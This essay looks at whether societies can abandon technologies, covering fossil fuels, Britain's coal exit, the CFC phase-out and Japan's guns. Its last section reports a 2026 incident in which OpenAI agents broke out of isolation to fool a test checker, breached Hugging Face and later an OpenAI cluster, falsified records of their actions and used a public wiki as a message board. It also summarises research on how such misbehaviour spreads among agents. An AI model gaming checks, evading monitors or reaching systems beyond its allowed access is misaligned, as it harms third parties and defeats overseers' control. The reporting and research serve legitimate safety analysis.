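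Power stations and industry account for more than three-quarters of committed emissions but only about $5 trillion of the $22 trillion that all the equipment was worth. Scrapping them all would therefore destroy roughly $10 worth of equipment for each tonne of emissions avoided. The total loss would be large but bearable, since $5 trillion was about 6 per cent of what the world produced in a year. The replacements would cost much more, however, and closing the old plants before the new ones were ready would leave people in the position of the city without lorries.

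Tong and colleagues also calculated what would happen if people kept using their existing fossil-fuel equipment but built no more of it. Emissions would fall by about 10 per cent a year, halving in less than seven years. Most of the fossil economy would disappear within a generation unless people kept paying to renew it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a system that sustains itself.

### Britain gives up coal power

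Britain's exit from coal power is a partial test of how quickly a fossil energy system can be stopped. London had a public coal-fired power station by 1882, and in the 1950s coal produced more than nine-tenths of the country's electricity. In 2012 it still produced about 40 per cent. The last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024.

European pollution rules closed many of the older coal plants, and from 2013 the government set a minimum price on power stations' carbon emissions, which made coal more expensive to burn than gas. Companies also built wind farms, and people used less electricity. In 2015 the government announced that it would end coal power within ten years, which gave plant owners time to plan. The country did not run short of electricity as the plants closed.

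So people who relied on a fossil technology did stop using it, in twelve years and at a bearable cost. But by 2012 Britain had already been through the painful decline of coal mining, which had employed more than a million people in the 1920s and now employed only a few thousand. Miners had fought pit closures in a year-long strike in 1984 and 1985 and lost, and many mining towns never fully recovered. Countries where coal still employs hundreds of thousands of people face a harder choice. Britain also had gas-fired plants ready to replace coal, though these burn a fossil fuel too.

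Steelmaking shows how hard it is to stop using coal before a replacement is ready. In April 2025 the owner of Britain's last two blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe, was preparing to close them. Parliament met on a Saturday to give the government power to keep them running, partly because a blast furnace is very hard to restart once it cools. Britain had recently stopped using coal for power, but ministers now had to secure shipments of coking coal for the furnaces.

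### Replacing a fuel and using less energy

Hagens objects to examples like Britain because, he argues, rich countries have cut their emissions partly by moving factories abroad. This applies only weakly to the end of coal power, since people still use the electricity in Britain, though some now comes through cables from Europe. It is a fair objection to national totals. According to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the decade before, but some of those emissions may have moved to other countries.

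A country's emissions can fall because factories move abroad, so the world total is a better test. CICERO's *New figures confirm* (2025) puts fossil emissions in 2025 about 10 per cent above their level in 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. For 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4 per cent, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Emissions from oil would fall by 1.9 per cent, while those from coal would still rise by 0.6 per cent.

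This small fall is weak evidence of a lasting decline. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects anything from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise, and attributes the decline largely to the conflict in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Emissions also fell when the Soviet Union broke up, after the 2008 financial crisis and, by 5.7 per cent, in the pandemic year of 2020, but each time they later reached new highs. The climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré expects another rebound "when the oil tensions go away" (The Straits Times, *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables*, 2026).

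Hagens wrote in 2020 that renewable energy was adding to fossil fuels without replacing them, much as coal had added to wood. People now burn more wood than they did before the Industrial Revolution. By CSIRO's figures, the growth of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid a further 0.5 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026, about two-thirds of what rising demand would otherwise add. If that yearly gain were 50 per cent larger, it would cover all the growth in demand, and anything beyond that would begin to displace fossil fuels. China, which produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil emissions, may be close to this point. Clean power met nearly all the growth in its electricity demand in 2025, according to Sustainability by Numbers' *What happened to global carbon emissions this year?*. India's emissions, however, are rising by 4.4 per cent this year, and E&E News' *1.5 degrees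 ‘no longer plausible’ as global emissions hit record* (2025) reported that the International Energy Agency had revived a scenario in which fossil fuel use keeps growing until 2050.

The evidence on total energy use gives Hagens more support. The world's use has fallen only in bad years, such as 2009 and 2020, and has soon recovered. He holds that energy must rise "in lockstep" with output and cites a correlation of 99.4 per cent between the two from 1965 to 2012, but any two quantities that rise steadily will be highly correlated. By his own figures, the energy used per dollar of output fell from 11 megajoules to 8 over the same period, a drop of 27 per cent. He also says that energy use grows as output to the power of ¾, which would mean that an economy twice as large needs only 68 per cent more energy.

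Some rich economies have grown while using less energy. The European Union's energy use fell by about a fifth between 2006 and 2023, and Britain's has fallen by roughly a quarter since 2000. Moving factories abroad explains part of this, but replacing fuels also reduces the total. A coal plant turns about 40 of every 100 units of energy in its coal into electricity and loses the rest as heat. A wind farm that supplies the same 40 units replaces all 100 units of coal, so measured energy use drops by 60 units while the electricity supply stays the same.

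The claim that total energy use cannot fall therefore seems too strong, although the world has not yet achieved a lasting fall. Stabilising the climate requires replacing fossil fuels, which is possible even if energy use keeps rising. Rising energy use is more worrying for people who want to dig up less of the Earth. Hagens points out that the extraction of ores, fuels, timber and other materials grew 3.2-fold between 1970 and 2010, almost as fast as the economy, and an economy that ran on sunlight could still use more materials every year.

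### A slope with a deadline

The history of fossil fuels has no obvious threshold. People became dependent on them over three centuries, one mine, railway and petrol station at a time, and each addition made them a little harder to give up. The blog Do the Math compares this to people stepping onto a raft in a gentle stream. At first they can hop back to the shore, but other streams join and the water gets faster. According to the blog, there is a waterfall ahead, but the loss of freedom it describes is gradual.

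In Arthur's example, the abrupt change comes during the move away from the old technology, when the seventh buyer chooses an electric car without a subsidy. From then on, increasing returns favour the new technology. Parts of the electricity industry seem to be near or past such a point, while steel and fertiliser are not.

A slow exit from fossil fuels does harm, however, because CO2 accumulates in the air. The Global Carbon Project estimates that people can emit only another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5 degrees, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. No plausible plan would replace the world's power stations, cars and furnaces that quickly. So people have almost certainly lost the ability to stay below 1.5 degrees just by cutting emissions, even though they can still stop burning fossil fuels.

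Stopping would not undo the warming either. Once net emissions reach zero, temperatures should roughly level off, but they would stay high for centuries unless people removed CO2 from the air. Planting forests removes some. All the newer methods combined, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, now remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

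## Ozone-depleting chemicals and Japan's guns: technologies that were withdrawn

In The Technium's *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, Kevin Kelly writes that societies have very rarely given up a working technology without replacing it with something superior. Giving up fossil fuels would therefore be unusual by his account. He lists four cases. The Byzantines lost the recipe for Greek fire, a weapon that burned on water. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, had no successors. Islamic scholars lost a huge medical encyclopedia by the physician Al Razi. And Japan gave up guns for two centuries.

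The first three cases look like accidents. Nobody decided to give up Greek fire. The recipe was lost because the few people who knew it kept it so secret. We can learn little from such losses about whether a society can get rid of a technology on purpose. Only Japan's abandonment of guns would be deliberate, and historians now reject much of that story.

Kelly's rule also excludes technologies that people replaced with something better. That makes sense if the question is whether technology ever goes backwards, but people who want to get rid of a harmful technology are usually glad to have a replacement, as Britain was when it closed its coal plants. The most complete example is the withdrawal of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which Donges and colleagues cited against Haff.

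### A chemical in every kitchen

CFCs came into use in the 1930s as a safer coolant for refrigerators, which until then had often contained poisonous gases such as ammonia or sulphur dioxide. CFCs were cheap, nonflammable and barely toxic. Manufacturers soon used them in air conditioners and spray cans, to blow the bubbles in insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. By the mid-1980s the world used about a million tonnes a year.

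This makes CFCs a better test of the superorganism argument than household reactors or modified crops, which society restrained before anyone depended on them. Shops, hospitals and computer factories already relied on CFCs. But the dependence was one-way, whereas coal, steel and railways had all needed one another. The factories that made CFCs had no special need of the refrigerators that used them, for example. A company could therefore replace CFCs in spray cans without disturbing their use anywhere else.

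### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains, CFCs drift through the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) can then destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

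Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can start again and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Manufacturers objected that nobody had observed this damage. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but set no limits on production.

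Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station was thinning dramatically each spring. Before 1979, nobody had recorded less than 220 Dobson units of ozone. NASA's lowest readings fell from 194 in 1979 to 124 in 1985, and to 73 in 1994. Chemists had expected a slow, slight thinning because they had not allowed for the icy clouds of the Antarctic winter, on whose surfaces chlorine turns into more destructive forms.

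The abrupt change came from atmospheric chemistry, not from links between technologies. It helped the people who wanted to act, because a hole the size of a continent was much easier to explain to voters than a forecast. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

### How the treaty worked

No government could have inspected every refrigerator. The protocol instead had each country report a simple sum:

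consumption = production + imports − exports

A fairly small number of chemical plants made all the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone had about a quarter of the market. If the plants made less, everyone who used CFCs had to use less, whether or not they had heard of the treaty.

The targets started low and became stricter:

- 1987: richer countries agree to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.
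- 1990: they agree to end it by 2000.
- 1992: they move the date forward to 1996.
- Poorer countries get more time and have to finish by 2010.

The original target would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept building up. But it convinced manufacturers that the market for CFCs would shrink, which made substitutes worth developing. DuPont had opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs altogether. It also had a commercial motive, since it could sell the substitutes at a higher price once the cheaper product was gone.

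The protocol also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying outside. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and buying their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country saves $50 million a year by staying outside, but loses $1 million in trade for each country that has joined. With 20 members, it is $30 million better off outside. With 80, it is $30 million worse off, so it joins, which increases the loss for each country still outside. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade rules gave the treaty a tipping point of this kind. Here, links between countries made possible a tipping point that increased people's control.

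Poorer countries objected instead that they had done little to cause the problem and could not easily afford new equipment. China and India did not join in 1987. In 1990 the members set up a fund, paid for by the richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching, and both countries joined within two years. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion, a small sum for a worldwide change in refrigeration.

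All this would have been much harder without substitutes. Spray cans could use other gases or a simple pump. Electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water, or solder them so that they needed no cleaning, and some firms saved money. Refrigerators were more difficult, and many manufacturers switched first to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then to HFCs, which do none.

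But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so replacing CFCs with them created a new problem, as Ellul would have expected. In 2016 the members agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs as well. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 164 parties have ratified it, and the cuts should avoid up to 0.5 degrees of warming by the end of the century. Ellul would be right that the work never quite ends, but people kept control of it, since each replacement did less harm than the one before. Even the HFCs warm the climate less than many of the CFCs they replaced.

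### Ninety-nine per cent gone, and still in the air

Countries have withdrawn 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances from use, according to a WMO figure reported in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* praises the treaty and notes that every country has ratified it.

The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly. CFCs still leak from old insulation and landfills, and those already in the air last for decades or longer. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared, according to government scientists quoted in IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). The international assessment of 2022 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over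 most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. In 2026 American government scientists expected the Antarctic hole to recover in the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

The size of the ozone hole varies with the weather, so a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The 2026 hole was larger because an unusually strong ring of wind around the pole kept the air cold. It would have been another one to two million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been as high as in 2000.

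People stopped making CFCs within a generation, but reversing the damage will take most of a century. The ozone should return once the chlorine disappears. This delay is different from hysteresis, where people would have to push the atmosphere back past its old state for the ozone to recover.

### The foam factories

The treaty's hardest test involved CFC-11, a type of CFC once common in foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and his colleagues announced that somebody had probably started making it again around 2012.

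Montzka's team inferred the new emissions from the rate at which CFC-11 was disappearing from the air. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and sunlight destroys 2 per cent, or 100,000 tonnes, a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, people must have released the other 50,000. If in later years it falls by 37,000, they must be releasing 63,000. The team found a rise of about this size, 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter more than before. Changes in the wind could explain part of the slower decline. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. Old foam could not explain the rise, because it doesn't suddenly start leaking faster.

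Two investigations then found much of the source. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked well. In 2019 an international team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and calculated where the wind had come from whenever the readings jumped. They traced about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

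Enforcement worked, but it took about seven years, and the treaty's own reporting system missed the cheating. It also took some luck, because the stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Nobody traced roughly half of the increase, and many other industrial regions have no station nearby. The network may be getting worse, since WMO warned in 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

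### Did Japan give up the gun?

By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths were copying them within two years. They soon made improvements, including, according to Kirkus Reviews, a waterproof cover for firing in the rain. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, units with firearms made up about 30 per cent of its forces.

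In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that after 1637 the Japanese abandoned guns for more than two hundred years and went back to the sword. The book appealed to people who hoped the world could give up nuclear weapons in the same way. Some reviewers were wary of its lessons. Perrin thought Japan had proved that an economy without growth can support a prosperous and civilised life, but Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, could not see how Japan had proved this.

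The factual problems with Perrin's account were more serious. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) summarises archival findings by Japanese historians since the 1980s. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain, one of the territories that made up Japan, had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, after Perrin's date for the change. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number later grew. One estimate for the whole country is 150,000 to 200,000 guns.

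Farmers used these guns to hunt and to frighten away the boar and deer that ate their crops. They hardly ever used them on people. Enomoto describes an informal agreement that lords and villagers would not fire on each other. When villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals. Villages also decided who could be trusted with a gun, and refused a man they judged selfish.

Japan's production of guns and its use of them in war both declined. Sakai, one of the two main centres, produced nearly 3,900 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by the end of the century. Gunsmiths knew of the more advanced flintlock from 1643, but it never spread.

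Peace alone might explain this decline, but the historian Alexander Astroth disagrees. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy (2021), quotes his view that the government deliberately ended gun-making. The dates partly support him, since production peaked about fifteen years after the last serious fighting and fell most steeply after new restrictions on village guns. But the restrictions could hardly have lasted if anyone had needed to fight a war.

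### One government and no foreign war

The Tokugawa family, which ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, had defeated its rivals and wanted none of them to rearm. From 1607 it required the gunsmiths of Kunitomo, the other main centre, to get permission for their sales. It later paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not look for other customers. Like the fund for CFCs, the stipend made the rule easier to accept for people who would otherwise have lost their living. Guards on the main roads searched for guns being brought into the capital, Edo. They also looked for lords' wives trying to leave, whom the government kept there as hostages.

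Even so, some lords broke the rules. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade and then set up a hidden gun works, according to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*. For two centuries this hardly mattered, because a lord with a few hundred extra matchlocks could not overthrow the government and Japan faced no foreign invasion.

Japan's restraint on guns lasted more than two hundred years, until the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with warships in July 1853 and demanded that the country open its ports. (Kelly gives the date as 1879, the year Perrin's history ends.) The government could no longer defend the country with old matchlocks, so it had to let the domains rearm. Two of them, Satsuma and Chōshū, bought modern rifles from foreign traders and led the forces that defeated the Tokugawa in 1868.

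Japan came much closer to giving up the gun after the Second World War. The Allied occupation ordered a general disarmament, and by Enomoto's figures the authorities had confiscated nearly 800,000 handguns, rifles and hunting guns by the end of March 1946. People with a licence could still keep the hunting guns they needed.

### What each country or company gave up

People who stopped using CFCs kept their refrigeration and insulation by using substitutes. Japan's government instead reduced the need for guns by stopping lords from fighting one another, and guns that still had a use remained. Farmers were allowed guns to keep boar out of their rice, for example, because they had no good substitute.

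The Japanese case is therefore an example of steering that succeeded while it lasted, but it does not show that a society can erase a technology. Japan still had the knowledge and many of the weapons, which is partly why it could rearm so fast. By contrast, a company that wanted to return to CFCs today would have to rebuild factories and find customers whose equipment could still use them.

### The withdrawals nobody remembers

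Two cases are too few to show how often such efforts succeed, and longer lists have their own problems. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kelly looked for large-scale bans on technologies over the past thousand years and found about 40. He concluded that bans only postpone technologies, and that the bans have become shorter as technological change has sped up.

His chart, however, includes only bans that have ended. Suppose ten countries ban something in 1990. Five lift the ban after five years, and five still have it in 2026. The chart would show an average of five years, but the true average so far is more than twenty and still rising. Leaving out current bans can also produce the trend Kelly noticed. A chart drawn in 2026 could include a ban from 1500 that lasted three centuries, but it could include a ban from 1990 only if it lasted 36 years or less, so recent bans would look short even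 if nothing had changed.

Successful withdrawals are also easy to forget. Match factories used white phosphorus, which rotted their workers' jaws, until a treaty of 1906 and a safer ingredient ended the practice. Drivers used leaded petrol for most of the twentieth century, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Few people think of these as technologies that humanity gave up, because we still have matches and cars. Missing failures bias the record in the other direction. Historians seldom record an attempt that fails in its first year, so the failures we know about are probably a small share of the total. Nobody has a list of attempts from which to calculate a success rate.

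### Conditions for reversal

The cases are more useful for showing what made withdrawal possible. Four conditions stand out.

1. People have a substitute, or no longer need what the technology did.
2. Few producers make it, so that a government or a treaty can act on them instead of on every user.
3. Somebody can detect cheating.
4. Those who cheat do not gain a decisive advantage over those who comply.

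CFCs met all four conditions fairly well, but Japan's guns met the first three only in part. When inspectors surveyed the Kishū domain, they approved about 7,000 guns and confiscated about 8,000, so more than half of those they found had escaped the rules. Japan's controls survived such violations while the fourth condition held, and failed soon after it stopped holding. A Chinese firm with illegal CFC-11 could sell slightly cheaper foam, whereas a Japanese domain with modern rifles could take over the country.

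This suggests that the fourth condition matters most, at least for weapons and anything else that gives its owner power over rivals. A treaty can survive some cheating if it brings only a small profit and can be stopped later, as happened with CFC-11, but detecting it after seven years is useless if one successful cheater can overpower every rival.

People can create some of these conditions. In 1980 there was no good substitute for CFCs in refrigerators, and a country that kept using them would have faced no penalty. Regulation then made substitutes profitable, and the trade rules penalized countries that stayed out of the treaty. So even if a technology doesn't meet these conditions today, people may be able to withdraw it later.

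Dense links between technologies make them harder to replace. Refrigerators, spray cans and circuit boards each needed their own replacement for CFCs, but engineers could work on them separately and finish in different years. If each replacement had depended on the others, they would all have had to be ready at once.

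## Groups of AI agents in 2026: rule-breaking that spread

AI agents can adopt a new plan that another program proposes, unlike the trading programs in the flash crash, which followed fixed rules. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. It chooses an action, such as a web search, reads the result and then chooses the next action. A company can run thousands of copies of the same agent at once, each with its own task.

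Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call a system's behaviour emergent if it arises from the interaction of the parts and nobody could deduce it from the parts alone. The superorganism argument predicts losses of control of this kind. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into another company's computers. The published record of their messages to one another can be used to check how far the group differed from its members.

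### Eleven days in July

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a collection called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and use security flaws. It meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the isolation failed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the fullest account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its employees and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and data.

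Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers but assumed, in their written reasoning, that an automatic checker would reject any answer reached by the wrong method. They spent days trying to fool the checker, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the checker worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the attack could not have improved any score.

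The dates come from OpenAI's account and from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*:

- 12 May: during training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents.
- Late May: a team at OpenAI sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handle the July problems don't learn how serious this is.
- 4 to 8 July: heavy agent activity brings down an internal service. Staff rebuild it, which happens to erase the board, and agents set up a new one.
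- 11 to 13 July: agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- 19 July: a security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the test runs.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI says publicly that its models did it.

Agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". After Hugging Face shut them out, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access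 to one of its research clusters.

The agents divided up the work. One agent, while it was active, issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might teach the group something. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It adds that some of the coordination may have been a distraction, and the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

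These figures are approximate. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove confidential details from their report. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, and these agents ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions, although the investigators found only small tests of this. The investigators could compare the transcripts with the messages on the board, so they are unlikely to have got the overall picture wrong.

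### The wiki, the pauses and a second escape

OpenAI says that immediately after the incident it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 18 August it announced that it had also stopped some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training runs stayed on hold while work on customers' products continued. It also reported that the agents had got into four services besides Hugging Face.

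Another episode came to light in early September. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed the takeover. Someone later went through the wiki's editing history and found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. They had exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. The self-identification is weak evidence because anyone can write it in a post, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board. In one respect this was worse than the July board, because OpenAI could erase a board on its own computers but the wiki belonged to somebody else.

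On 20 September a research model in training got limited access to the internet and consulted an outside chatbot, which its task did not allow. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. An automatic stop should then have ended the run but did not, and about two and a half hours passed before anyone halted it.

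OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. On 25 September, the day the pause became public, the company also disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only with additional safeguards and expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

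OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

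The incidents disclosed since then have been smaller. On 18 November OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, but never ran them. That month the US Secretary of Homeland Security repeated a suggestion that superintelligent AI might have caused failures at Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the aviation authority. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug.

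### How one agent's plan becomes another's

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, explain such incidents as an epidemic in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. In their account, an agent first breaks a rule without prompting from another, which they call a mutation. Other agents see its work and continue it. Some recover, meaning they notice the problem and stop. The group gets out of control if the behaviour spreads faster than agents recover or people isolate them.

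Wu and colleagues tested the middle step, adoption, in 20 scenarios. They had a modified model write the start of a job that was already going wrong, then gave it to another agent as work in progress and told that agent to continue. Across four set-ups, agents carried out harmful acts in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent of tasks that were already going wrong when they took over. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to do harm when taking over such a task than when asked outright to do the same harmful thing.

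Testing agents one at a time can miss most of the risk. Suppose one agent in 10,000 breaks the rules unprompted. A company that tests a hundred agents will probably see nothing wrong, but if it runs 20,000, the chance that at least one breaks the rules is about 86 per cent.

How far the plan spreads from there depends on how many others see that agent's work. If each agent passes its work to a single successor, even a 95 per cent chance of adoption produces an average chain of only 20 agents, and a 40 per cent chance produces fewer than two. But on a shared board with 500 readers, each case leads to five more if only 1 per cent of readers adopt the plan, a reproduction number far above 1. On these figures, removing the board would reduce the spread more than halving each agent's chance of adopting the plan.

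Wu and colleagues wrote the bad beginnings in the Tencent study on purpose, so it does not show that any of this happened by itself. They say they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak or measure how often agents misbehave unprompted. They also examined publicly available test set-ups. In one, supposedly separate runs could exchange data, which is a possible route for contagion, but the study does not show that agents would find it.

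The agents may also have behaved alike in July because they were alike. About 95 per cent were copies of one model, and many were stuck on tasks with the same defect, so they shared a common weakness, like the carmakers whose suppliers all bought pigment from the same factory. The messages show that behaviour also spread between agents, since hundreds switched to attacking Hugging Face after one of them posted a method that worked. But 700 copies of one model agreeing to a plan is much weaker evidence of persuasion than 700 different people agreeing to it would be.

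### Conventions that tip and posts nobody answers

Two experimental studies looked for thresholds in groups of agents more directly. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents play a game in which the program repeatedly picks two at random and each tries to choose the same word as the other. The agents remember recent rounds, so the group tends to settle on one word. The researchers then add committed agents that always use a different word, and work out how many it takes to get the rest to switch to it. They do this for populations built on four openly available models, using simulations and a mathematical model of large groups.

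The share of committed agents needed to change a population's word depended heavily on the pair of words. For one pair, in populations running a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 per cent could move everyone from the first word to the second, but moving them back took more than 63 per cent. Another pair needed 21 per cent in one direction and 29 per cent in the other. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible however many there were.

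A group could sometimes replace one word with another more easily by going through a third. Suppose it takes half the population to replace word A with word B, but only 10 per cent to replace A with C and 15 per cent to replace C with B. A group too small to replace A with B directly could then do it in two steps. Flint and colleagues found real routes of this kind, but fewer than 10 per cent of the routes through one intermediate word needed less total commitment than the direct route.

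The gap between 3 and 63 per cent looks like the problem of the city that could not return to walking just by abolishing the fuel subsidy. The agents' problem is simpler to fix, because their operator can erase their memories and start again. The game also leaves out what mattered in July, since its agents choose between two harmless words, breaking no rule and giving up nothing when they switch.

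The other study suggests that large groups of agents may be bad at acting together. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Moltbook had 1.6 million registered agents, of which 174,458 were active in the data. No one replied to 93.5 per cent of posts. A few hubs attracted most of the comments, and the agents that commented on them hardly interacted with each other. Lu and colleagues argue that this pattern prevents new behaviour from taking hold, however capable the agents are.

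A set of 1,040 simulations tested how a norm spreads among simple programmed agents. In some runs, the norm could pass between two agents, while in others agents met in groups of three or five and followed the majority. With groups of three, a norm that started with 5 per cent of the agents ended with under 2 per cent, while one that started with 15 per cent ended with about 97 per cent. The critical starting share, above which the norm tended to take over, was roughly 10 per cent for groups of three and 15 per cent for groups of five. Near that share, every run ended with either almost all agents adopting the norm or almost none.

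This is as clear a threshold as any in the network models. But it supports the explanation of Moltbook less well than Lu and colleagues suggest, because a norm that started with 5 per cent of agents reached about 91 per cent even when they met only in pairs. Groups made the change more abrupt and also harder to start. The researchers then repeated part of the work with 22 language models. Their measure of group structure was the same for every model because they had fixed in advance who would talk to whom, but some models almost always adopted the norm and others almost never did.

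Moltbook is also a poor sample of independent agents. Two-thirds of the accounts showed at least one sign of being puppets, such as duplicated posts. The July agents had a few dominant coordinators and still acted together, probably because so many of them were trying to fool the same checker, whereas agents on Moltbook have no common task. So the number of links between agents doesn't predict whether they will act together. A thousand agents with the same problem and one message board can attack a company, even though a million linked agents may do nothing together.

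### Whether anyone had lost control

OpenAI aimed to keep the agents apart and offline, and it failed for at least eleven days. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in September a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, so by this description the computer scientist Stuart Russell was right to call the incident a significant loss of control.

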